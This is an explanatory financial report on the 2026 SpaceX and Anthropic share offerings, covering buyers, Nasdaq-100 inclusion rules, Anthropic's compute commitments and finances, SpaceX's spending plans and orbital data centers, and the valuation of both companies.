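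## Who bought the shares?

Investment funds bought most of the stock in both public offerings, and individuals took about a fifth of SpaceX's. Seven technology companies bought all of Anthropic's private placement. Index funds came later and bought on the exchange. The rough amounts, counting the banks' extra shares, are:

| Buyers ($ billion) | SpaceX | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Institutions, in the IPO | about 69 | at least 75 |
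| Individuals, in the IPO | about 17 | up to 19 |
| Seven technology companies, in the placement | none | 26 |
| Nasdaq-100 index funds, on the exchange | about 8.5 | 4.6 to more than 12 (forecasts) |

The last row doesn't add to the money raised, because index funds buy shares that someone else already owns.

### Institutions and their orders

Institutional investors, such as mutual funds, pension funds and hedge funds, ordered roughly $400 billion of Anthropic's stock and less of SpaceX's. Lipschultz, Kniazhevich and Ludlow (2026), in *SpaceX’s Record IPO Is Said to Draw Over $350 Billion in Demand*, put institutions' SpaceX orders at more than $250 billion, out of more than $350 billion from institutions and individuals combined. Quartz (2026) reported that roughly 1,000 institutions had placed orders. For every dollar of stock they received, institutions had ordered about $3.60 in SpaceX's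 sale and up to $5.30 in Anthropic's.

Both ratios overstate how much investors wanted. In an example from the newsletter IPO Watch, orders come to twice the stock on sale, so an investor who orders 100 shares can expect to get 50, and one who wants 100 will order 200. But if everyone does the same, orders rise to four times the stock, and an order for 200 shares still brings in only 50. Reports of strong demand can therefore lead investors to order more, which raises reported demand again. SpaceX's reported total went from about $150 billion to more than $350 billion within days, and some of that growth probably came from investors inflating their orders. The main restraint is that an investor who exaggerates too much might get the full amount and have to pay for it or offend the banks.

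Several institutions each ordered about $10 billion or more of SpaceX's stock, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Is Well Oversubscribed With $10 Billion Orders* (2026). If each company's offering had filled all orders at its average rate, an institution that ordered $10 billion of SpaceX stock would have received less than $3 billion, and Altimeter, which requested $5 billion of Anthropic stock, would have received about $0.9 billion. Banks don't divide stock evenly, so the actual allocations could have been quite different.

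Institutions had ordered about $325 billion more Anthropic stock than they received. The share price is rough evidence that most of those unfilled orders did not reflect firm demand at the $83 offering price. On November 24, the fourth day of trading, the shares fell as low as $81.91. If most of the orders had been firm, buyers should have stepped in before the price fell that far. But AI stocks were falling that week, so some investors may have changed their minds.

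### Individual investors

SpaceX planned to reserve 30% of its offering for individual (retail) investors. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s $75 billion IPO is well oversubscribed as order books close* noted that they typically get less than 10% of deals this size. Retail investors received about 20%, or $17 billion, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Investors at US Brokers Got at Least One IPO Share* (2026).

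Retail orders would have covered a 30% allocation more than twice, so lack of interest doesn't explain why it was cut to 20%. Quartz reported about $70 billion of retail orders the day before trading began, and the final totals suggest closer to $100 billion. Individuals received somewhere between 17 and 25 cents of stock for each dollar they ordered, slightly less than institutions did on average.

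SpaceX spread these shares widely. Every eligible customer who asked for stock through Robinhood, Charles Schwab, Fidelity, SoFi or E*TRADE received at least one share, though it was hard to buy as many as one wanted.

Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its IPO for individuals, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). If individuals received the full 20%, they invested almost $19 billion, slightly more than individuals invested in SpaceX's sale.

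### How global was the demand?

Japanese retail investors bought $2.2 billion of SpaceX stock, according to *SpaceX raises $75B in largest IPO ever, Japan gets $2.2B* (Dina, 2026). That is about 13% of all the stock individuals bought, and it partly justifies the work SpaceX did to register the offering in Japan.

The rest of the world apparently bought much less. Quartz reported that, shortly before pricing, SpaceX's banks planned to sell less than 10% of the shares, worth at most $8.6 billion, to international buyers. If they kept to that plan, individuals in Japan bought more than a quarter of the international portion, leaving the rest for foreign institutions and individuals in the other countries where SpaceX made a public offer.

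SpaceX's sale therefore reached investors around the world, but most of the money came from American investors. Allocations are an imperfect measure of demand, however, because the banks may have cut foreign orders more heavily, and American funds also invest for foreign clients.

There is less evidence about who bought Anthropic's shares. Australians held about 1.3 million of them in early December, according to The Queenslander's *Anthropic nabs Nasdaq 100 spot after wild post-IPO ride* (2026). That is about 0.1% of the shares in the public sale, though some of the holders probably bought on the exchange instead.

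### The seven companies in Anthropic's placement

Google and Nvidia supplied $20 billion of the $26 billion placement. The financial newsletter *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the amounts below from the final prospectus.

| Buyer | Amount ($ billion) | Shares (million) | Business connection with Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 10.0 | 120.5 | Cloud services and its own AI chips |
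| Nvidia | 10.0 | 120.5 | AI chips |
| AMD | 2.5 | 30.1 | AI chips |
| Broadcom | 1.0 | 12.0 | Leases chips to Anthropic |
| Micron | 1.0 | 12.0 | Makes memory for AI chips |
| Microsoft | 1.0 | 12.0 | Cloud services |
| TSMC Partners | 0.5 | 6.0 | Part of TSMC, which manufactures AI chips |

Some of this money came from earlier agreements. Google used an option from an earlier financing agreement. AMD had committed to invest up to $5 billion in a July hardware supply contract, and its purchase met half of that commitment. A year before the IPO, Nvidia had disclosed an agreement to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors infers that the placement fulfilled this agreement, but The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks to invest in Anthropic’s mega IPO, sources say* (2026) described Nvidia as still considering the investment in September.

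The companies had committed fixed sums before the price was set, so their participation is little evidence that they thought $83 was a good price. Anthropic paid the banks no fee on these shares. At the 56 cents a share it paid on the public offering, the fee would have been about $176 million.

Amazon, another major supplier, didn't take part. It already held a much larger claim through convertible notes, debt that it can exchange for Anthropic shares at about $3.37 each. Notes with a face value of $6.2 billion were worth $152.8 billion in shares at the offering price.

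### Does the money go in a circle?

Suppose Microsoft pays a dollar for Anthropic stock, and Anthropic uses that dollar to pay its Microsoft cloud bill. Microsoft has its dollar back, reports a dollar of revenue and still owns the stock. If the computing cost Microsoft 60 cents to provide, Microsoft has in effect bought a dollar's worth of Anthropic stock for 60 cents.

The money can also take a longer route. A dollar from Nvidia might go to Anthropic, then to SpaceX as rent for data centers full of Nvidia chips, and back to Nvidia when SpaceX orders more chips.

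When suppliers invest in their customers, investors worry that the suppliers' sales may look like independent demand even though the suppliers partly paid for them, which can inflate the suppliers' share prices. They also worry that if a customer gets into trouble, the supplier will lose its sales and its investment at the same time. Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel had this problem after 2000, when customers they had lent money to went bankrupt.

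The worry applies only to the extent that the investment causes the purchase. If Anthropic would have paid Microsoft anyway, Microsoft paid full price for the stock and the sale was genuine. This seems true of most of the placement. Anthropic had already committed to pay Microsoft at least $47.2 billion by June 2033, and it had plenty of cash before the IPO. The whole $26 billion is about 3% of Mowshowitz's estimate of Anthropic's compute commitments. AMD is a clearer case of circular finance, because the same contract covered both the chips and the investment.

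The main reply to this worry is that Anthropic has real customers, who paid it $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) reported that about 44% of revenue in the first nine months came through cloud companies' marketplaces. Anthropic therefore also depends on these suppliers for sales, but the money comes from the businesses that use Claude through the marketplaces.

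Like other investors, suppliers also expect Anthropic to grow and want a share of the gains. Amazon's notes show how large those gains can be. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, so Google seems to care about Anthropic's sales as well as its own.

The reply is weaker for supplier loans. Rijo reported that $42 billion of Broadcom notes cover Anthropic's chip rent, with 9% interest that accumulates rather than being paid in cash. The notes equal about a third of the $125 billion in rent Anthropic expects to pay Broadcom over five years. Broadcom's credit directly pays for its own product, and the amount is far larger than its $1 billion share purchase. Anthropic can repay the debt if its revenue keeps growing quickly, but if growth stalls, Broadcom will have reported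 sales that it financed itself.

### How index funds become buyers

An index fund holds the stocks in an index in proportion to their weights. When a company joins the index, the fund has to buy its stock at the market price and sell a little of everything else to pay for it. IPO investors can then have a large group of buyers to sell to, so companies care how soon they can join.

In 2026 Nasdaq made it much faster to join the Nasdaq-100, which covers the largest nonfinancial companies on its exchange. It consulted investors in February, announced the new rules on March 30 and applied them from May 1, six weeks before SpaceX's first trade. Companies can now join after 15 trading days if they rank among the index's 40 largest. Smaller companies must still wait at least three months, although MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) described the faster route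 as the rule for all companies.

Nasdaq also dropped its requirement that at least 10% of a company's shares trade freely. Both SpaceX and Anthropic sold less than that to the public, so they would probably have failed the old test.

In its summary of the consultation, Nasdaq (2026) reported that most professional investors supported faster entry, and some wanted it even faster than proposed. Several individuals objected that it would leave the market less time to find a sensible price and would push savers' money into unproven or overvalued companies. Nasdaq played down these objections by noting that the submissions were almost identically worded, but the objections could still be right. SpaceX joined the index before publishing its first quarterly results as a listed company, and Anthropic will too. Index funds can't wait for those results before buying, as ordinary investors can.

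Nasdaq also had a commercial interest in the change because it competes with the New York Stock Exchange for listings. Parekh (2026) writes in the newsletter *AI* that SpaceX reportedly made early entry a condition of choosing Nasdaq.

S&P Dow Jones Indices, which unlike Nasdaq doesn't run an exchange, considered similar changes for the S&P 500 and rejected them. It kept its 12-month wait, its 10% minimum float, and its requirement that a company report a profit both in its latest quarter and over its latest four quarters combined (S&P Dow Jones Indices, 2026). This decision matters more than Nasdaq's because about $24 trillion is tied to the S&P 500 (Bloomberg, *S&P Weighs Rule Changes That Would Speed SpaceX S&P 500 Entry*, 2026), compared with just over $800 billion for the Nasdaq-100. S&P did loosen the float rule for its total-market indexes, which cover nearly all US stocks, so funds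 that track those indexes could buy the shares much sooner.

| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trade | June 12, 2026 | November 19, 2026 |
| Joins the Nasdaq-100 | July 7, 2026 | December 21, 2026 |
| Earliest S&P 500 entry under the 12-month rule | June 2027 | November 2027 |

SpaceX joined the Nasdaq-100 on the new schedule. Anthropic could have joined on December 11, but Nasdaq moved its entry to coincide with the index's annual reshuffle.

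The profit test could keep both companies out of the S&P 500 for longer. Analysts at Evercore ISI don't expect SpaceX to make an annual profit until 2027, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX and Other Mega IPOs May Wait Years* (2026). Anthropic's reported profit falls when its share price rises, because it must count any increase in the value of Amazon's remaining notes as a loss. Those notes convert into about 1.5 billion shares, so each $10 rise in the share price takes about $15 billion off reported profit. A large charge for the last quarter of 2026 would stay in the four-quarter total until early 2028.

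### How a small float limits the buying

The Nasdaq-100 normally weights a company by the full value of its listed shares. For a company with a small float, the new rules limit this to three times the value of the float. Nasdaq (2026) gives the example of a $1 trillion company with a 6% float, worth $60 billion, and index funds with $600 billion in total. The middle row below is Nasdaq's result, and the other two scale it up or down in proportion:

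| How the index counts the company | Value counted | Index funds buy | Part of the float |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Float only | $60 billion | $2 billion | 3% |
| Three times the float (the new rule) | $180 billion | $6 billion | 10% |
| Full value | $1 trillion | $33 billion | 56% |

The limit prevents index funds from having to buy more than half of the available shares, but they still have to buy three times as many as they would if the index counted only the float.

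SpaceX's float was worth $86 billion at the offering price, so funds buying 10% of it would have spent $8.6 billion. That is close to Parekh's figure of $8.5 billion for SpaceX's entry in July.

Forecasts of how much Anthropic stock index funds will buy vary widely. Bloomberg Intelligence expects $4.6 billion (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100*). Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) relayed an estimate of $6 billion, and Parekh reported that JPMorgan expects more than $12 billion. At the December 3 closing price of $121.04, the shares from the public sale were worth $136 billion, 10% of which is about $14 billion. This rough calculation supports JPMorgan's figure, although the index's total value has changed since Nasdaq prepared its example.

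Even $12 billion would be only about 1.5% of the money in Nasdaq-100 funds. Someone with $10,000 in such a fund would own about $150 of Anthropic stock. The funds' buying doesn't guarantee a higher price, because traders know the date in advance and can buy first. The Queenslander reported that SpaceX's shares fell nearly 7% on the day they joined the index.

Index funds will also have to buy more as lock-ups end and more shares become freely tradable. Nasdaq updates its float figures every quarter and raises the company's weight to match. If the proportions in its example hold, the funds would buy only about a tenth of the newly tradable shares.

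## What is the money for?

Both companies will probably spend most of the money on compute, although neither has to follow a detailed budget. A US prospectus must include a "use of proceeds" section that gives the main purposes of the money and a rough amount for each. But a company without specific plans can say so, name general purposes instead, and reserve the right to change them. Investors may have a legal claim if a company misled them about its plans, but usually not if it changed them later.

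Cash is also interchangeable, so if SpaceX spends its IPO money on rockets, it can put more of Starlink's profits into data centers. Anthropic's contracts with suppliers are a better guide to where its money will go, and the best evidence for SpaceX is what it has been building.

### What has Anthropic promised to buy?

By the time it sold its shares, Anthropic had committed to pay $900.9 billion, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Most of this isn't debt in the ordinary sense, because the payments fall due as suppliers deliver the capacity. They are spread unevenly:

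| Period | Payments ($ billion) | Average per year ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | about 449 | about 30 |

The average after 2030 is low because Anthropic has signed fewer contracts that run that far ahead. The low figure doesn't mean that the company expects to need less compute then.

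Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, listed the minimum amounts that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, described another large item, which belongs to a program called Anthropic Direct. Instead of buying a finished cloud service, Anthropic leases chips and has partners find the sites and power and run the buildings. It hopes this will be cheaper and make it less dependent on cloud companies that also compete with it. The largest known commitments are:

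| Supplier | Amount ($ billion) | Type | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom | 125.2, before interest | Leased chips | Five years |
| Google | At least 121.3 | Cloud services | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| SpaceX | Up to 120.5 | Rented data center capacity | Into 2029 |
| Amazon | At least 110.0 | Cloud services | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to 86 | Cloud services | Varies |
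| Microsoft | At least 44.9, later 47.2 | Cloud services | November 2026 to June 2033 |

The figure for Nscale and Lambda, two young companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, comes from an earlier draft of the prospectus, which Parekh summarized. The network company Akamai is one of the smaller suppliers. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't name it, but Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, found an $11.6 billion commitment in Akamai's filings.

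The $900.9 billion total probably leaves out most of the SpaceX contract, so these amounts shouldn't be added up and compared with it. In an earlier version of the prospectus, Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) attributed about $45.8 billion of that to longer-term commitments and $4.3 billion to conditional ones. That leaves about $20 billion, but a full year of the SpaceX contract costs about $37 billion at its highest monthly rate. The difference would make sense if Anthropic counted payments to SpaceX only up to the earliest dates the contract could end.

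### Why do the published totals differ?

Some totals are lower because they are older. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters story based on a confidential draft, covered six partners. Anthropic signed more contracts after that draft, and its October prospectus left the overall total blank. Mowshowitz's figure of roughly $800 billion dates from the week of the prospectus. In a November 2 amendment, Anthropic gave the total as $895.4 billion, including contracts signed after the end of September. Rijo reported that its minimum commitment to Google alone had risen by $6.8 billion in a week. Another amendment on November 10 brought the total to $900.9 billion.

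Other totals include different items. Forlini's range of $542 billion to $567 billion combines $417 billion of compute contracts with $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. She reported the Broadcom leases separately. Parekh's $750 billion includes up to $150 billion still under negotiation. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) gave $671.5 billion, based on its own list of signed contracts, each counted at its maximum value.

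Beyond the $900.9 billion it has promised, Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements that don't fix an amount, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Most of this is for extra Google chips. That would bring the total to about $1.05 trillion or more, so "about $900 billion" fairly summarizes what Anthropic has promised but is probably too low as a forecast of what it will spend.

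### Which contracts can Anthropic leave?

The Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts are the hardest to end. If Anthropic uses less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can end any of the three contracts if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. It can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. But it can't end the contracts just because it has fewer customers than it expected.

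Another $213.8 billion, about a quarter of the total, is less certain. Either someone has a right to end the contract, or the supplier must first obtain financing, a building or regulatory approval. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda ends if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on its facility. Almost all of the $213.8 billion falls due after September 2027. These conditions limit what Anthropic would owe if the AI boom ended, but many depend on the supplier's circumstances, so Anthropic can't use them whenever it wants to save money.

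Anthropic has more control over the timing of Anthropic Direct. It secures data center space early and waits to order some of the chips until it knows how many it needs. This seems sensible, since the chips cost much more than the buildings and lose value faster.

Reselling unused capacity is a weaker protection. Even where a contract allowed it, Anthropic would mostly want to resell when demand for AI was falling, and other companies might be trying to resell then too. Reselling could work better if Anthropic lost customers to a rival, because the rival would need more compute.

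### Can Anthropic pay?

Anthropic had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The share sales added $117.6 billion, including the banks' extra shares. Before fees, the sums are:

| | $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| Cash and short-term investments | 131.9 |
| New money from the share sales | 117.6 |
| Total available | 249.5 |
| Commitments | 900.9 |
| Still to come from revenue or borrowing | 651.4 |

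The money in hand covers 28% of Anthropic's commitments. The company has almost two decades to find the rest, and it already has large revenues.

If revenue stopped growing now, Anthropic could nearly meet its commitments through the end of 2030, but it would use up all its cash. In the third quarter it took in $17.0 billion and spent about $5.7 billion on things other than compute, excluding a $2.0 billion non-cash charge. That leaves $11.3 billion a quarter for compute, or $192 billion by the end of 2030. Together with the money in hand, this comes to about $442 billion, $10 billion short of the $451.6 billion due by then.

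If revenue fell by half and other costs stayed the same, the shortfall by 2030 would be about $154 billion. Kahn (2026) emphasized this risk in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, noting that Anthropic's compute bills are largely fixed but its customers can leave at any time. Both estimates leave out taxes, interest and any compute that Anthropic buys outside these commitments, including from SpaceX after the earliest exit dates. But revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, so a long period without growth would be a sharp change.

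Anthropic can also borrow. It had $14.8 billion of unused bank credit at the end of September, and Forlini listed up to $77 billion of financing from suppliers: $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. A Broadcom note left unpaid for five years at 9% interest would grow by 56%. Rijo found that the rate on new notes rises to 13% if Anthropic issues them during a breach of the agreement.

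### What if the suppliers can't borrow?

Anthropic also depends on its suppliers' access to credit. Its prospectus warns that some suppliers rely on outside financing to buy chips and build capacity, and that if this financing becomes unavailable or more expensive, "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered."

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains how one of these arrangements works. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company created to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. That company leases the chips to Anthropic for five years and uses the rent to repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold, and it covers most of what lenders would still be owed on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charge 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion, which has no such protection, compared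 with 5.75% on the largest protected part. The difference is partly due to Broadcom's support and partly because the protected lenders are repaid first.

The buildings have separate loans. Five projects borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers for Fluidstack, which supplies Anthropic. Google has promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Anthropic's promise to pay thus helps its suppliers borrow the money they need to deliver what Anthropic has agreed to buy.

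Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing. Its best evidence is that investors arranged much of this debt before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, and that some of them lent without Broadcom's protection. By late October, Elon Musk was claiming that debt markets had almost closed to companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centers. Musk had an interest in saying so, since SpaceX competes with the smaller cloud companies he had in mind. But Epoch AI's evidence predates the autumn fall in AI stocks, and most of it involved Broadcom or Google backing the borrower, so it is weaker evidence about companies such as Lambda and Nscale.

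If a supplier fails to deliver, Anthropic generally won't have to pay for the missing capacity, but it could have to turn customers away, delay new models or buy compute elsewhere at a higher price. In the third quarter, it bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute at a much higher price than it pays under its long-term contracts.

### How will SpaceX divide its money?

SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told employees in a December 2025 memo that a share sale could pay for frequent Starship flights, data centers in space and a base on the Moon. The memo came before the xAI merger, which added expensive data centers on the ground.

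If SpaceX divided the $85.7 billion it received in the same proportions as its 2025 capital spending, about $53 billion would go to AI, $17 billion to Starlink and its other connectivity services, and $16 billion to rockets and spacecraft. At the proportions of early 2026, AI would get about $65 billion. These figures are only illustrative, since SpaceX can change its priorities and also has Starlink's profits and borrowed money to spend.

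The capital spending figures also understate the cost of Starship, because much of it is research and development, which SpaceX deducts from profit and doesn't count as capital spending. The AI satellites depend on Starship too. According to Fortune, SpaceX expected the rocket to begin carrying payloads to orbit in the second half of 2026.

Nearly all of the AI spending so far has been for data centers on the ground, since SpaceX hasn't launched any AI satellites yet. How much of the IPO money it spends on these satellites will depend on whether the first ones work.

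### Do data centers in orbit make sense?

SpaceX's AI satellites would fly in sun-synchronous orbit, a path over the poles that can keep their solar panels in sunlight almost all the time. The strongest argument for them is speed, because new power plants and grid connections can take years and customers already want more compute than anyone can supply.

Heat is an obvious engineering problem. Space has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. An ideal flat radiator at 60°C gives off about 1.4 kilowatts per square meter, counting both sides. A satellite with 100 kilowatts of chips would need at least 70 square meters of radiator, and a gigawatt of capacity would need about 0.7 square kilometers. Building that much radiator seems possible, but it would all have to be launched.

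Weight is a more serious constraint. SpaceX assumes in its launch plans that each metric ton of satellite will carry 100 kilowatts of computing. One of Nvidia's recent server racks uses about 120 kilowatts and weighs about 1.4 tons, before adding solar panels or radiators. SpaceX could remove much of the rack's metal, but a whole satellite running 120 kilowatts of computing would still have to weigh less than the rack does now.

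In orbit, radiation can cause errors and gradually damage chips, and broken parts are hard to replace. Training a large model also requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, which is much harder across separate satellites than inside one building. Answering users' questions is a better fit because a single satellite could do it. SpaceX has asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for this purpose, about a hundred times the size of the Starlink network. Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public* noted that the prospectus had lengthy warnings about running such large constellations.

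The cost case for orbital data centers looks weak at present. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic suggest that a gigawatt of AI chips costs roughly $35 billion and its buildings about $11 billion. Five years of electricity at six cents per kilowatt-hour would add only $2.6 billion. Orbit doesn't make the chips cheaper, so it can save at most the cost of the buildings and electricity, about $13 billion per gigawatt. At 100 kilowatts per ton, a gigawatt of satellites would weigh 10,000 tons. Building and launching them, excluding the chips, could cost no more than about $1,300 per kilogram to break even.

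SpaceX now charges outside customers several thousand dollars per kilogram for the launch alone. Starship might lower that price a lot, but even $1,300 per kilogram is probably too high for orbital computing to compete on cost, because a building on Earth can house several generations of chips and a satellite carries only one. Orbital computing is therefore unlikely to be cheaper than ground data centers soon. It could still be worthwhile if there weren't enough power on the ground and customers would pay extra for computing in orbit.

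### Why would lenders object to chips in space?

In a chip-backed loan, the lender can seize and sell the chips if the borrower stops paying. In November 2026, lenders reportedly objected to the possibility that SpaceX would send chips securing its loans into orbit.

A lender can't collect a satellite from orbit, and the chips on board would be worth little to anyone who couldn't operate it. A buyer would need control of the satellite, the right to use its radio frequencies and probably SpaceX's network. The satellite could also fail or burn up in the atmosphere before SpaceX repaid the loan. Chips in Memphis lose value too, but another company can rent them where they are or move them.

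SpaceX could keep the chips it uses as loan collateral on the ground and pay for the orbital ones with money from shareholders. IPO money suits this kind of experiment better than secured debt because SpaceX never has to repay it. Shareholders would then bear more of the loss if the satellites didn't work.

### How much does SpaceX depend on Anthropic?

The compute contract between the two companies has grown well beyond the $1.25 billion a month that SpaceX described before its IPO. 龙, in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光*, relayed a Reuters report that an early draft of Anthropic's prospectus put its maximum value at $84.5 billion. By October the maximum was $120.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the terms:

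| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion, expected from December |
| Total | About $44 billion to $46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End | May 2029 | Sometime in 2029 |
| Earliest notice | After three months | January and March 2027 |

There are now two main agreements, and either company can end each one on 90 days' notice once its initial period is over. The first could end by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May. The headline value of $120.5 billion is therefore a poor guide to how much SpaceX can count on.

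Before the IPO, SEC staff asked SpaceX whether it should publish the agreements, as companies must when their business depends substantially on a contract. SpaceX answered that its business didn't depend on these agreements, because it could easily find other customers for the chips or use them itself, and because either side could leave at short notice. Musk had written a few days earlier that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term.

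SpaceX's argument looks less convincing now. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, about $5.0 billion. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter, about half of SpaceX's total if its other revenue stayed the same. SpaceX might well find new tenants while compute is scarce, and already rents to Google and the startup Reflection AI. But replacing half its revenue at the same price would be hard in a downturn.

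Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, and Cape Fear Advisors expects it to drop the SpaceX contract first. But nearly all of the $213.8 billion of conditional commitments falls due after September 2027, months after either company could end the SpaceX agreements. If other suppliers are late or can't borrow, Anthropic may have to keep renting from SpaceX. SpaceX could also give notice first if it wanted the chips for Grok or found a customer willing to pay more. Anthropic would then have 90 days to replace the chips.

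## Are the companies worth what investors paid?

Both prices depend on profits that neither company makes yet. At $83 a share, investors paid about 19 times Anthropic's run-rate revenue. On a simple projection, they will earn 10% a year if revenue grows by about 23% a year for a decade and a quarter of that revenue ends up as profit. That seems possible for a company that grew 47% in its latest quarter, but it requires much better margins than Anthropic has now. SpaceX would have to grow faster to justify its price, and about a third of its latest revenue came from a single customer.

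### What was each company worth at its offering price?

| | Anthropic at $83 | SpaceX at $135 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares issued | about 13.2 billion | about 13.1 billion |
| Market value | $1.1 trillion | $1.77 trillion |
| Shares including options, awards and similar rights | about 18 billion | about 13.7 billion |
| Fully diluted value | $1.5 trillion | about $1.85 trillion |

Anthropic's two values differ because it has promised nearly 5 billion shares that it hasn't issued yet. Some are promised to employees through options and stock awards. Amazon's remaining convertible notes could become another 1.5 billion shares. Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* found the same gap when Anthropic had set only a price range. At the top of that range, $78 a share, the company was worth $1.02 trillion on issued shares and as much as $1.4 trillion fully diluted.

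FutureSearch pointed out that financial data providers normally report the smaller figure, while news stories often use the larger one. The choice matters to a long-term buyer. If Anthropic earned $100 billion in some future year, that would be $7.60 a share with 13.2 billion shares but only $5.60 with 18 billion.

SpaceX's values are closer together, partly because its issued shares already include the 1.3 billion that Musk can vote but hasn't earned. Without those shares, its market value would have been about $1.6 trillion.

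Anthropic's price was lower than some of its backers had hoped. In August, several told the Financial Times that they expected a valuation of at least $2 trillion (Gerut, 2026). By October, some investors had lowered their expectations to about $1.5 trillion after seeing the company's latest financial figures (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion*, 2026).

### Is Anthropic profitable?

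Anthropic is close to breaking even on its operations, but its net losses are enormous. These are its 2026 results, with the first quarter calculated by subtracting the second from the half-year totals:

| $ billion | January–March | April–June | July–September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Operating expenses | 6.4 | 10.6 | 17.5 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
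| Net loss | 14.4 | 66.3 | 23.3 |

Anthropic's revenue rose to $16.96 billion in the third quarter from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and was more than in the whole first half. But Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

Compute cost Anthropic $8.95 billion in the first half, more than half of its operating expenses, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. Staff cost $3.15 billion, and sales, marketing and partnerships cost $3.17 billion.

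Anthropic attributed its $567 million operating loss in the third quarter mainly to the $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of charges for a program that matches employees' donations to charity. Those charges used no cash, and without them Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Anthropic also reports an adjusted profit that leaves out the donation charges and employees' stock pay. Nolan reported that the adjusted profit margin fell from 19% of revenue in the second quarter to 15% in the third. Adjusted profit still rose slightly, to about $2.5 billion. Leaving out the donation charges seems reasonable for judging how the business is doing. Leaving out stock pay is more questionable, because employees would presumably want more cash without it, and the new shares leave other shareholders owning a smaller part of the company.

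Franzen reported that Anthropic's day-to-day operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used in the first half, despite an operating loss of $693 million. Some of that cash came from the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers, so Anthropic can't count on repeating it.

AsiaOne reported that run-rate revenue had reached $81 billion by the end of October, up $10 billion, or 14%, in a month. Three months at that pace would compound to 48%, almost exactly the growth of the third quarter, so growth seems to have stopped slowing, at least for a month.

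### How did a rising share value produce huge losses?

Almost all of Anthropic's net loss came from convertible notes and similar instruments, whose value rose as the company's value rose.

Suppose a startup borrows $100 and gives the lender a note that the lender can exchange for 10 shares. The shares are worth $10 each, so the note is worth about $100, and the startup records a debt of that amount. A year later the shares are worth $50 each, so the note is worth about $500 because the lender could exchange it for $500 of stock.

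If the startup records the note at its current value, its debt has grown by $400, and it must report that increase as a loss. When the lender takes the shares, the $500 debt disappears from the accounts and shareholders' equity rises by $500, so the startup never pays the $400 in cash.

Anthropic's version was much larger. Of its $80.7 billion net loss in the first half, about $72.4 billion came from changes in the value of its notes and other financing instruments, and Franzen identified another $8.7 billion of non-cash charges. Most of the third quarter's $23.3 billion loss had the same cause. These reported losses grew as investors valued Anthropic more highly. If its share price falls, the remaining notes will produce an accounting gain.

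Mowshowitz dismissed the first-half loss, arguing that the notes were already "de facto converted." Amazon is very unlikely to ask for its money back when it can convert the notes to stock at about $3.37 a share, so he is right that they probably won't drain Anthropic's cash.

The notes still have a cost to other shareholders, who will own a smaller part of the company when Amazon gets shares for a small fraction of what the public paid. The fully diluted value of $1.5 trillion already counts those shares, so an investor who uses that figure and also subtracts the notes as a debt is counting the same cost twice.

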